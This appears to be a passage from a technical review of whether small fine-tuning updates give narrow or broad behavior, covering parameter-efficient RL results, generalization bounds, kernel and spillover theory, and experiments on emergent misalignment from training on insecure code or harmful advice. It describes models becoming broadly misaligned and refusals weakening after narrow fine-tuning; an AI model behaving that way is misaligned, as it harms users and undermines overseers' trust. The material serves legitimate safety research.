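| Test | Before training | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
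| Minerva | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

With 196 parameters, the average rose by 12.9 points, or 87 percent of the 14.9 points gained from training every weight. More than half of that rise came from AIME and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 problems. Morris and colleagues also took the results in the first and last columns from an earlier study, so differences in evaluation could affect the comparison. Still, the scores for 196 parameters are close to those for full fine-tuning on all six tests.

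The number of parameters needed varies by model. Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer parameters to get within 5 percent of the results of full fine-tuning, which fits Aghajanyan and colleagues' earlier finding. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar ability. One Llama model reached 85 percent on GSM8K with 500 parameters but barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, some of the improvement could come from recalling familiar solutions, which would help much less on unfamiliar problems than a general improvement in reasoning.

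All the tests were in mathematics. Training transferred somewhat to the harder competition problems, but Morris and colleagues say the results may not extend to fields such as science or creative writing.

### Why RL needed fewer parameters

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between RL and SFT by the amount of information in their training signals. The GSM8K run sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards contain at most 90,000 bits at 1 bit per answer. An SFT dataset of 7,500 example solutions, each 100 tokens long, would contain 750,000 bits at 1 bit per token.

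Either amount is far more than the 208 bits that 13 parameters can store. RL and SFT differ in which information gets into those parameters. In RL, features of an answer unrelated to the reward vary from sample to sample, and their effects tend to cancel out. In SFT, nothing marks which parts of an example matter, so a solution's phrasing counts as much as its reasoning. A very small update may then use up its capacity on phrasing.

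Morris and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. The source of the answers could also matter, since SFT used answers from elsewhere while RL used the model's own. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this difference affects forgetting. Running SFT on the model's own correct answers, with the same 13 parameters, would help separate the two explanations.

This account somewhat supports the idea that a small update has room only for surface features. But when SFT had too little capacity, the model barely improved even on its training problems. If it had learned a narrow behavior, it would have scored high on those problems and failed elsewhere.

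The weak result for SFT does not conflict with the success of rank-1 safety training, which also used SFT. In models of that size, rank-1 LoRA across the feedforward layers trains more than a million parameters, and SFT worked well in Morris and colleagues' experiments with about a million parameters or more. Refusals also probably take less capacity to learn than mathematical solutions, because refusals are so similar to one another.

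### A guarantee for very small updates

If an update contains few enough bits, a standard argument limits how much worse the model can do on new examples than on its training examples. It goes as follows:

1. Take one fixed model and n independent examples. The chance that its error rate on those examples is more than g below its true error rate is at most e^(−2ng²).
2. An update of b bits can produce at most 2^b different models. The chance that any of them looks that much better than it is comes to at most 2^b · e^(−2ng²).
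3. Set this equal to a small probability of failure, d, and solve for g:

g = √[ (b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n ]

So with probability at least 1 − d, whichever of these models training produces will have an error rate on new examples at most g above its error rate on the training examples. Aghajanyan and colleagues use similar compression bounds to explain why fine-tuning works with so few examples.

For the 13-parameter update, b is 208 and n is 7,500. With d at 0.05,

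g = √[ (144.2 + 3.0) / 15,000 ] ≈ 0.10

A model that gets 9 percent of its training problems wrong would therefore get at most about 19 percent of new problems wrong. For 120 parameters, g is about 0.30. For a rank-1 LoRA update with 3 million parameters, it is about 47, and for an update to all 7.6 billion weights, it exceeds 2,000. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the last two values don't limit it. Models with large updates often do well on new examples anyway, but this argument can't explain why.

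The guarantee holds only if the code that turns 13 numbers into a new model, including the random matrices and the choice of which layers share parameters, is fixed before anyone looks at the training examples. Breaking this rule slightly weakens the guarantee only slightly. Someone who tried 1,000 codes and kept the best would add about 10 bits, and g would rise from 0.099 to 0.101.

The starting weights must also be independent of the training examples, which is more of a problem in practice. A model that had memorized all 7,500 answers during pretraining would make no errors on them with an update of zero bits, yet it might fail on most new problems. If Qwen saw GSM8K problems during pretraining, the calculation above doesn't strictly apply to it.

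Finally, the bound applies only to new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. A model that solves English word problems and fails at everything else could satisfy it. The bound limits how much a tiny update can rely on memorizing individual cases, but it doesn't cover other kinds of input, so it can't show whether a small update produces broad or narrow behavior.

### What the update redirects

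An update of 13 numbers can improve a model's mathematics, so the model must already have most of what it needs. Those numbers take up 208 bits, too few to store arithmetic or the English needed to read a word problem. The update mostly changes how the model uses the abilities it already has. Morris and colleagues suggest that it changes the style of the answers, for example by making them longer, which often helps with mathematics.

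In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used RL with LoRA to improve a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They think LoRA quickly taught the model the format of good reasoning while preserving its knowledge. Their evidence is indirect. The best version of the model usually appeared around the time that measures of format and length became unstable. When they varied LoRA's rank from 4 to 64, average scores on six tests stayed between 47.0 and 48.9 percent, compared with 41.2 percent before training.

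One of those tests, GPQA, has 198 graduate-level science questions. The model scored 31.8 percent before training. After training on 1,390 mathematics problems, it scored the same at rank 4, 35.4 percent at rank 16 and 38.4 percent at rank 64. This is weak evidence that smaller updates transfer less to a new subject, because the difference between the lowest and highest ranks is only 13 questions, there was one run at each rank, and chance can easily shift a score on a test of this size by 3 points. Overall scores were also lowest at rank 64.

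How broadly an update affects a model depends on what it makes the model do differently. If one of the 13 numbers makes the model work longer before answering, the effect could extend to chemistry, law, or any other subject where the model can reason in steps. If that number instead makes the model recall solutions from pretraining, only similar problems will be affected. Either change could fit in the number's 16 bits. Small updates can also have broad harmful effects, since even rank-1 adapters can cause emergent misalignment.

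A refusal update that relies on the model's existing ability to recognize harm would have the same gaps as that ability. The Qwen model in Ivanova's experiments hardly separated harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir, so a rank-1 update trained on English refusals would probably have little effect in Bashkir. Training every weight on the same examples might not do much better, because they contain no information about which Bashkir requests are harmful.

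## Working out how far a small update spreads

An update of thirteen numbers can make a model better at mathematics, but you can't tell from its size which other inputs it affects. If the update is small enough, you can work this out with simple calculus from the update and, for each input, the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights.

### The first-order rule

Take any single number that a model computes from an input x, and call it f(x). For refusals, a convenient choice is the log-odds of refusing, ln(probability of refusing / probability of complying). The gradient g(x) lists how fast f(x) changes as each weight changes. If fine-tuning moves the i-th weight by a small amount Δᵢ, f(x) changes by about gᵢ(x)Δᵢ. Adding this up over all the weights gives

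change in f(x) ≈ g₁(x)Δ₁ + g₂(x)Δ₂ + … = g(x) · Δ

This is the first-order rule. It can also be written so that size and direction are separate:

g(x) · Δ = ‖g(x)‖ · ‖Δ‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the update and the gradient. The norm of the update, ‖Δ‖, is the same for every input. Halving it halves the effect on the training examples and on everything else. A small norm therefore makes an update weak, but it can't make an update narrow. That depends on how the gradients differ from one input to another.

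### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights and computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the output is the log-odds of refusing. The gradient with respect to the weights is then the input itself, and the first-order rule is exact. Every input has a first coordinate of 10, and the second coordinate measures a feature that only some inputs have. The training input is (10, 3), and an unrelated input is (10, 0). The goal is to raise the output on the training input by 3, which multiplies the odds of refusing by about 20.

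The shortest update that does this points along the training input's gradient:

Δ = 3 · (10, 3) / (10² + 3²) ≈ (0.275, 0.083)

Suppose a linear model has two weights, the training input is (10, 3), and an unrelated input is (10, 0). The smallest update that raises the training output by 3 adds about 0.275 to the first weight and 0.083 to the second. Its norm is 3/√109, or about 0.29. It also raises the output on the unrelated input by 10 × 0.275 = 2.75, which is 92 percent of the increase on the training input. Adding 1 to only the second weight also raises the training output by 3. That update has a norm of 1, more than three times as large, but it doesn't change the output on the unrelated input.

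Both updates have rank 1, because a matrix with one row can't have a higher rank, so rank doesn't separate broad updates from narrow ones here. Sparsity doesn't either. The updates (0.3, 0) and (0, 1) each change one of the two weights, but the effect of (0.3, 0) carries over completely and the effect of (0, 1) doesn't carry over at all.

If the shared coordinate is 1 instead of 10, the training input becomes (1, 3) and the unrelated input (1, 0). The shortest update is now (0.3, 0.9), with a norm of 0.95, and only 10 percent of its effect carries over to the unrelated input.

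| Shared coordinate | Update | Norm | Rise on training input | Rise on unrelated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.275, 0.083) | 0.29 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 10 | (0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.95 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 3 | 0 |

Gradient descent on this one example always moves the weights along the training input's gradient, so it ends at the shortest update. It would find (0, 1) only if something else in the training, such as a penalty for changing behavior elsewhere, ruled out the shorter solution. For the shortest update, the share of the effect that reaches another input x′ is

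carry-over = g(x) · g(x′) / ‖g(x)‖²

Neither the norm nor the rank of the update appears in this formula.

The update (0, 1) affects any input with a nonzero second coordinate, so it isn't narrow in every sense. If that coordinate measures whether a request is harmful, the update strengthens refusals of harmful requests on any subject without affecting harmless ones, which is the purpose of refusal training. If it measures the presence of a phrase common in the training prompts, rewording a request is enough to avoid the update's effect.

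### Why wider models need shorter updates

Now widen the model by repeating each coordinate N times, so that the training input consists of N tens and N threes. The shortest update that raises its output by 3 has a norm of 3/√(109N), while the unrelated output rises by

3 · 100N / (109N) ≈ 2.75

whatever N is. With N = 10,000, the norm is 0.0029 and no weight moves by more than 0.00003, yet the effect on the unrelated input is as large as before. As the model gets wider, the norm needed to fit the example shrinks toward zero and the effect elsewhere stays fixed.

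Real models don't grow by copying coordinates, and whether the norm shrinks this way depends on whether their gradients get longer with width. In practice, rounding to bf16 can also erase changes this small. But the example shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, and why no fixed norm counts as "small" in every model.

Some evidence suggests that the norm is a poor guide in practice too. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, describes a "drift paradox" in which fine-tuning moves weights by similar distances but leads to very different generalization. It also reports that, under fixed training conditions, performance on the new task and broad generalization follow a shared curve. Many methods for stabilizing fine-tuning mainly change how fast a model moves along that curve.

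### The kernel view of fine-tuning

The dot product of two gradients has a name, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

The kernel K(x′, x) measures how strongly training on input x affects the output on input x′. After one step of gradient descent on x, the output on x′ changes by about −η · χ · K(x′, x), where η is the learning rate and χ is the rate at which the loss on x changes with the output. In the two-weight model with a shared coordinate of 10, the kernel is 109 between the training input and itself, and 100 between the training input and the unrelated input.

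Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel in 2018 for extremely wide networks that start from random weights. The kernel of such a network barely changes during training, so its starting values can be used to predict the whole run. Fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained weights, so it was unclear whether the same approach would work there.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this with RoBERTa on 14 classification tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per label. Training shows kernel behavior if the first-order rule describes the change in outputs well and the gradients stay roughly the same throughout. Eight of the 14 tasks met both conditions consistently. On one sentiment task with 16 examples per label, a classifier built from the kernel alone was right 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for ordinary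 fine-tuning. When the task was to sort questions by type, the figures were 56.0 and 80.3 percent.

The prompt seemed to account for much of the difference. The sentiment prompt added "It was" and a blank to each text, so the model only had to fill in a word such as "great" or "terrible". The prompt for sorting questions was little more than a colon. The paper's theory predicts kernel behavior in very wide models when a prompt turns the task into something the pretrained model can already nearly do. Small updates to capable models would often fit that description. However, the test was lenient, because the first-order rule counted as working if the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

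Malladi and colleagues also proved that LoRA with a sufficiently high rank leaves the kernel between a task's examples almost unchanged. LoRA starts from a random matrix, and a random projection onto enough dimensions roughly preserves dot products. Where the theorem applies, limiting the rank does not by itself weaken the link between inputs. The theorem doesn't cover very low ranks, where a random projection can distort dot products badly. Experiments that vary the rank are a better test there.

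The optimizer also affects how far an update spreads. Early in training, Adam's steps depend mostly on the signs of the gradient's entries, so Malladi and colleagues derived a separate kernel for Adam. In the two-weight model, such steps would move both weights equally. The unrelated output would then rise by 2.31 instead of 2.75 with a shared coordinate of 10, and by 0.75 instead of 0.3 with a shared coordinate of 1.

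For a language model, the outputs are probabilities over tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, gives a one-step rule due to Ren and Sutherland for how training on an example (x, y) changes the log-probabilities on another input x′:

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the push from the training example, K carries it from x to x′, and A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. The rule applies directly to the first token of an answer, but full answers are more complicated. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) cautions that extending this framework to language models is not straightforward. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) gives some support for the extension. It reports that Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example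 on other inputs stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned.

### A lower bound on spillover

So far the calculations have concerned one input at a time. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, proved a result about whole populations of inputs. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's output on some evaluation population:

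spillover = ½ · average of (f_after(x) − f_before(x))²

Their explanation relies on the tangent space of the training examples, which contains every direction one can make by combining the gradients on those examples. For each direction v of length 1 in that space, one can calculate how much a step along v would change outputs on the evaluation population. The tangent-space overlap, γ, comes from the direction with the least effect:

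γ² = smallest value, over all such v, of the average of (g(x) · v)²

If γ is large, every direction available for fitting the training examples also changes outputs on the evaluation population. The theorem then says that, for small movements in a sufficiently smooth model,

spillover ≥ c · (γ · ‖r₀‖ / σ)²

Here c is a fixed constant, and r₀ lists how far the outputs on the training examples are from their targets before fine-tuning. The largest singular value of the matrix of training gradients, σ, limits how much the training outputs can change per unit of movement.

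In the two-weight model with a shared coordinate of 10, γ is 9.58, ‖r₀‖ is 3 and σ is √109, so the expression in brackets is 2.75, which equals the rise on the unrelated input. With a shared coordinate of 1, the expression is 0.3, and it also equals the rise. If the model gets wider by copying coordinates, γ and σ grow at the same rate, so the bound does not change while the norm of the update shrinks.

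The proof has four steps:

1. To fit the training examples, the weights have to move some minimum distance, at least ‖r₀‖ / 2σ.
2. Every step of gradient descent is a combination of the training gradients. These hardly change over a short distance, so almost all of the movement stays within the original tangent space.
3. By the definition of γ, any movement within that space changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ times its length, in the root-mean-square sense.
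4. The error in the first-order rule shrinks faster than the effect itself as the movement gets smaller, so for small enough movements it can't cancel the effect.

The theorem therefore holds partly because the update is short. The weights stay close to where they started, so they can't move out of the tangent space in directions that would leave the model's outputs on other inputs unchanged.

### Testing the bound in small models

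Awasthi and colleagues checked the theory on a linear model, a two-layer network, and a model with one attention layer followed by a small feedforward network. They pretrained each model on 5,000 artificial inputs from two populations, A and B. They then changed the labels on 8 to 100 examples from A, fine-tuned the model on those examples, and measured how its outputs on B changed.

In one set of experiments, inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, going from no shared directions to all six raised average spillover from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. The measured tangent-space overlap rose along with spillover.

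In another set, they kept the average of B the same but spread its inputs out, up to 64 or 80 times the original variance (the paper gives both figures). Spillover grew as the inputs moved farther from the fine-tuning examples, so distance alone doesn't protect an input. But the comparison exaggerates this effect, because in a linear model, making an input larger proportionally increases both the original output and any change to it. Spillover relative to the size of the outputs would be a fairer measure.

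The most relevant test of small updates added a penalty that pulled the weights back toward their pretrained values. In the attention model, this greatly reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the two populations overlapped heavily. The model could also fit changed labels on A and B when it trained on both together, so the spillover on B wasn't just due to B being too hard to learn.

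### What the bound leaves out

The theorem assumes squared loss, gradient descent, few training examples and small movement. Language models usually train with a different loss and Adam, and the largest model in these experiments was far smaller. Awasthi and colleagues offer their result as a plausible explanation for emergent misalignment, and say that confirming it for real language models will take more detailed experiments.

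The bound also gets weaker as the training set grows, because γ depends on the least effective direction and more examples add more directions. Suppose the two-weight model trains on both (10, 3) and (10, −3) to raise each output by 3. The only solution is (0.3, 0), which also raises the output on (10, 0) by the full 3. But the tangent space is now the whole plane, including the direction (0, 1), which has no effect on (10, 0), so γ is zero. The theorem then guarantees nothing, even though all of the effect carries over, so a low γ isn't evidence that an update is narrow. Each possible output token adds directions too. A thousand one-token answers with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could have a tangent space of up to 100 million dimensions, and its least effective direction may have almost no effect elsewhere.

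Spillover is also a looser idea than breadth, because it squares the change and so ignores its sign. On the input (−10, 0), the shortest update lowers the output by 2.75. This counts as much spillover as raising it by 2.75, even though it is the opposite of the trained behavior. Even a change in the right direction may be too small for most users to notice. If a harmless request starts with log-odds of refusal of −10, raising them by 2.75 increases the chance of refusal from about 0.005 percent to 0.07 percent. Some change in the outputs on new inputs is therefore necessary for the trained behavior to appear there, but not sufficient.

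### Overlapping activations in a language model

One objection is that real models have billions of weights. In a model with 7 billion, two random directions in weight space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.00001. If the gradients on unrelated inputs were like random directions, a small update on one input would barely change the model's behavior on the others.

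But gradients aren't random directions, because inputs share much of the computation. Consider one weight matrix processing one token, with incoming activations a. Let d be the rate at which f changes with each number the matrix puts out. The gradient for this matrix is then daᵀ, and the kernel for two inputs splits into two factors:

K = (d · d′) × (a · a′)

A single gradient step on one token makes a rank-1 change to a weight matrix. This changes the matrix's output for another input in proportion to the overlap between the two inputs' activations going into the matrix. How far the training carries over also depends on how similar the two inputs' loss gradients are at the matrix's output, so measuring activation overlap covers only one of the two factors.

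In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured activation overlap in two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code, then tested them on general user questions or questions designed to reveal harmful behavior. For each prompt, they compared activations before and after fine-tuning and called the difference a shift.

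The shifts on test prompts were in much the same directions as those on training prompts. The researchers reconstructed each test shift from the 128 main directions of the training shifts. At the last token of the prompt, the reconstructed and actual shifts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9.

Shifts also tended to be easier to reconstruct for test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. The table shows how much of this variation across test prompts a curve based on the earlier overlap explained, and how much it explained when random directions replaced those of the training prompts.

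| Where Zhang and colleagues measured activations | Training-prompt directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 32 of 64, last token | 83.9% | 3.4% |
| Layer 64, last token | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Layer 32, average over tokens | 24.6% | 9.0% |
| Layer 64, average over tokens | 17.7% | 1.0% |

The relationship is strong in one place and fairly weak elsewhere. Both measures are of activations, so it doesn't show that prompts with more overlap received more misaligned answers. In a separate analysis, the researchers could predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions in how aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning, using only activations from before it.

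Models that fitted their narrow training data more closely also tended to be more misaligned. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that fitted the data equally well and stayed much better aligned. This pattern is consistent with the spillover theorem, in which a larger change on the training examples forces a larger change elsewhere, but also with many other explanations. The activation measurements cover only Qwen models trained with LoRA, and the study did not measure the overlap between gradients.

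### Where the first-order picture fails

The first-order rule treats the gradient as fixed, but it changes as the weights move. The next correction takes account of this:

change in f(x) ≈ g(x) · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H(x) Δ

where H(x) describes how the gradient on x changes with the weights. This second term grows with the square of the update's norm, so the first-order rule generally works best for small updates. It can still mislead if the update is perpendicular to an input's gradient. The first term is then zero, and any effect comes from the second. In the two-weight example, (0, 1) is about 3.5 times as long as the shortest update. If the model were curved equally in all directions, its second-order effects would be about 12 times as large. An update can therefore look perfectly narrow by the first-order rule and still change unrelated outputs.

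Curvature may matter for safety. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks can weaken refusals, which is surprising if the updates are perpendicular to the directions that safety depends on. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this separation is unstable and collapses during gradient descent. In their analysis, alignment depends on a few sharply curved directions, which methods based only on gradients can fail to detect. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a distinct safety subspace and didn't find one, so the claim about a few directions remains in dispute. Springer, Lee and colleagues also studied the loss of safety during later training, not the spread of an unwanted behavior, but the same mathematics would apply to both.

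How far fine-tuning departs from its first-order (linear) approximation varies with the task and the settings. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa with LoRA while pulling its weights back toward their starting values with different strengths. On a sentiment task, the gap between the real model and its linear approximation was 1.71 with the strongest pull, 3.40 with the weakest and 2.79 with none. Accuracy hardly depended on how far the weights moved. It was 91.5 percent with an update of norm 0.37 and 91.6 percent with a norm of 2.52.

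Malladi and colleagues found that six of their 14 tasks did not consistently show kernel behavior, and their analysis of Adam covers only the early stage of training. Concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, which they cite, found that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large. For long runs, or for tasks far from anything the model can already do, the starting gradients may therefore be a poor guide to how far an update spreads. That would make the effect on other inputs harder to predict, but it would not be a reason to expect a small effect.

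## Testing whether smaller updates give narrower behavior

The most direct test of the inference is to train the same behavior with updates of different sizes and compare how far it spreads. The first-order rule predicts that a shorter update will have weaker effects everywhere but no narrower ones. But the rule is an approximation, and it doesn't cover cases where training is restricted to fewer directions. Several teams have run relevant experiments, nearly all on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

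### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, every run starts from the same model, uses the same data and changes one measure of size. Changing only one is difficult because the measures are linked. Raising LoRA's rank also raises the number of trained parameters and, unless the experimenter adjusts α, changes the scaling factor α/r.

The runs also have to learn the training task equally well. Suppose a model with a rank-1 update writes insecure code in 20 percent of its programming answers and misbehaves in 2 percent of ordinary conversations, while with a full update the rates are 80 and 8 percent. Both rates are four times lower with the smaller update, so it is weaker but not clearly narrower. One solution is to stop each run when it reaches a set score on new examples of the training task. Another is to train each size at several learning rates and compare the runs that reached similar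 scores.

Tests of breadth also need to cover more than one distance from the training data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built a grid of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They trained models on harmful answers from one cell and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment carried over to a new topic more readily than to a new task, so a test that changes only the topic will make a behavior look broader than one that also changes the task.

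Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a finer scale in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each of 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. (They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, so the relationship for single prompts is probably weaker.) On this scale, a behavior is narrower if it fades faster with distance. Neither team varied the size of the update.

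Controls also matter. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and random seed. This helps separate the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning on that kind of prompt. The length of the answers can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues found that about 40 safe examples seemed to cure a misaligned model, but the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

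### How many answers it takes

Misbehavior of this kind is often rare, so the samples have to be large. Suppose an experimenter wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Each model then has to give about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers. Telling 3.4 percent from 0.3 percent takes about 290 answers per model, while telling 3 percent from 2 percent takes about 3,800. The formula is rough at very low rates, since 290 answers at 0.3 percent would contain only about one misaligned answer.

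It also assumes that the answers are independent. They aren't if many of them respond to the same prompt, because some questions invite bad answers much more than others. If m answers share each prompt and have a correlation of ρ with one another, the required number grows by a factor of up to

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 answers to each question, a correlation of 0.02 between answers to the same question triples the variance of the estimated rate. Asking both models the same questions recovers some of the lost precision, because a provocative question affects both. Adding new questions improves precision more than collecting extra answers to the old ones.

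A fair test needs several training runs at each update size, because two runs that differ only in random seed can end with different rates of misbehavior. The seed sets things like the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA adapter. Ten thousand answers from one run give a precise measurement of that run, but they don't show how much the rate varies between seeds.

### Broad misbehavior from one rank-1 adapter

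Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned models on ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. Their standard test asks eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. After this training, roughly 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers counted as misaligned, compared with about 5 percent for an open Qwen coding model.

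Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. They used new sets of narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, and their improved models reached 99 percent coherence, compared with 67 percent in earlier work. The effect appeared in three model families, in models as small as 0.5 billion weights, and after full supervised fine-tuning.

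Rao and colleagues reproduced the rank-1 result in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights by training it on risky financial advice. A rank-1 adapter on one of that model's matrices has about 6,000 to 19,000 trainable parameters, depending on the matrix. That is around a millionth of the model's weights, so a very small update can affect behavior in situations very different from its training data.

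Rao and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but they didn't become much more willing to help with the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, the set Xue and Mirzasoleiman used to test refusals. Rao and colleagues' rank-32 adapter also produced misalignment, but it covered more matrices and used a different learning rate and scaling factor, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rank.

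### Misalignment that falls as rank rises

Drake and Eberstadt found the contrast between LoRA and full SFT in a larger study, in which they also varied the rank. They trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on the same insecure code at four ranks and collected 800 answers from each model, 100 to each of the eight questions. The last row of the table comes from separate runs. All figures are percentages.

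| Training | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose | Insecure code | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 79 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 86 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 92 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 93 |
| Full SFT | 0.3 | at most 1.6 | about 10 | 59 |

The smallest update caused the most misbehavior outside its training domain, the opposite of what we would expect if smaller updates gave narrower behavior. The second column shows the same decline at higher ranks among coherent prose answers alone. The decline is therefore not just a result of higher-rank models answering in code more often, even when the question had nothing to do with programming, which leaves fewer prose answers that could be misaligned.

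With rank-32 LoRA, training on insecure code led to 3.31 percentage points more misalignment than training on secure code, the control. The 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for the shared questions, was 0.84 to 6.28. With full SFT, the difference was 0.16 points, and the interval included zero. This contrast between LoRA and full SFT held across four training seeds. The full SFT result also stayed near zero across three learning rates and one to three passes through the data.

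The pattern did not extend to smaller models or to other data. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, misalignment stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank. Full SFT also does not always keep behavior narrow. Training on bad medical advice led to 22 percent misaligned answers, compared with 1 percent for good medical advice.

### Why a smaller update might spread further

Drake and Eberstadt explain the ladder by what each method can learn. In their account, full SFT can build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code. A low-rank update can't easily do this, so training instead strengthens the existing direction associated with misaligned answers, which they call a misalignment persona. This makes insecure code somewhat more likely, but it also makes bad answers to unrelated questions more likely.

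They tested this by moving the model's activations along the persona direction and measuring how the training loss changed. Before fine-tuning, the loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. After full SFT, the slope was only −0.004, as one would expect if the model no longer needed the persona for the task. LoRA's weight changes on insecure code also aligned with the persona 3.7 times as strongly as expected by chance, compared with about 1.4 times for full SFT.

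One of their control results fits less well. Moving along the persona direction also lowered the loss on secure code, with a slope of −0.37. If LoRA moves toward the persona because doing so lowers the loss, the effect should be about 70 percent as strong on secure code, yet LoRA on secure code caused almost no misalignment.

The researchers also tested whether full SFT activated the persona early in training and suppressed it later. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75 percent at the eight points they checked during training. They then reduced the finished update to its strongest directions, and even the single strongest one moved the model's activations away from the persona.

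The medical result needs a further assumption. Drake and Eberstadt propose that some training data lie close to broad misalignment already, so that fitting them leads there whatever the method's capacity. How openly harmful the data are doesn't explain the differences:

| Training data, full SFT | Rated harmfulness | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
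| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

They acknowledge that their direct measure of distance only weakly separates medical advice from code. Without a better measure, calling a dataset "close to broad misalignment" may mean little more than that training on it caused broad misalignment.

Keeping fewer directions of the medical update steadily reduced misalignment. But broad misbehavior doesn't require a high-rank update, since Turner and colleagues produced it with a rank-1 adapter. Truncating a finished update only shows how that particular solution is built, and training under a rank limit can find a different one.

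Li, Dai and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. In the 32-billion-weight Olmo-3.1 model, the misalignment directions they extracted after training on insecure code and after training on medical advice had an average cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made that model more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt found only partial overlap between their code and medical directions, with a similarity of 0.27. The capacity argument could still hold without a single shared persona, because it only requires that the pretrained model contain some direction that helps with the training examples and has side effects elsewhere.

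### How far to trust the ladder

The models in the ladder probably didn't learn the training task equally well. The rate of insecure code was between 1.4 and 5.4 percent across the LoRA ranks and about 10 percent after full SFT. But this rate is a doubtful measure of learning, because it was almost the same after full SFT on secure code (9.7 percent) as after full SFT on insecure code (10.8 percent). The average security score of the code also differed only modestly, at 37.2 and 32.0. These figures can't establish how much of the intended task any of the models learned. If the rate were reliable, it would strengthen the result, because the rank-1 model misbehaved most despite writing little insecure code. The loss on new examples of insecure code would have been a better basis for matching the models.

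The ladder has one run at each rank, so chance differences between runs could also affect the results. At rank 32, the paper reports misalignment rates of 3.4, 4.75 and 5.1 percent in different places. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to extract the persona direction from several fine-tuned models, one of which gave a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers.

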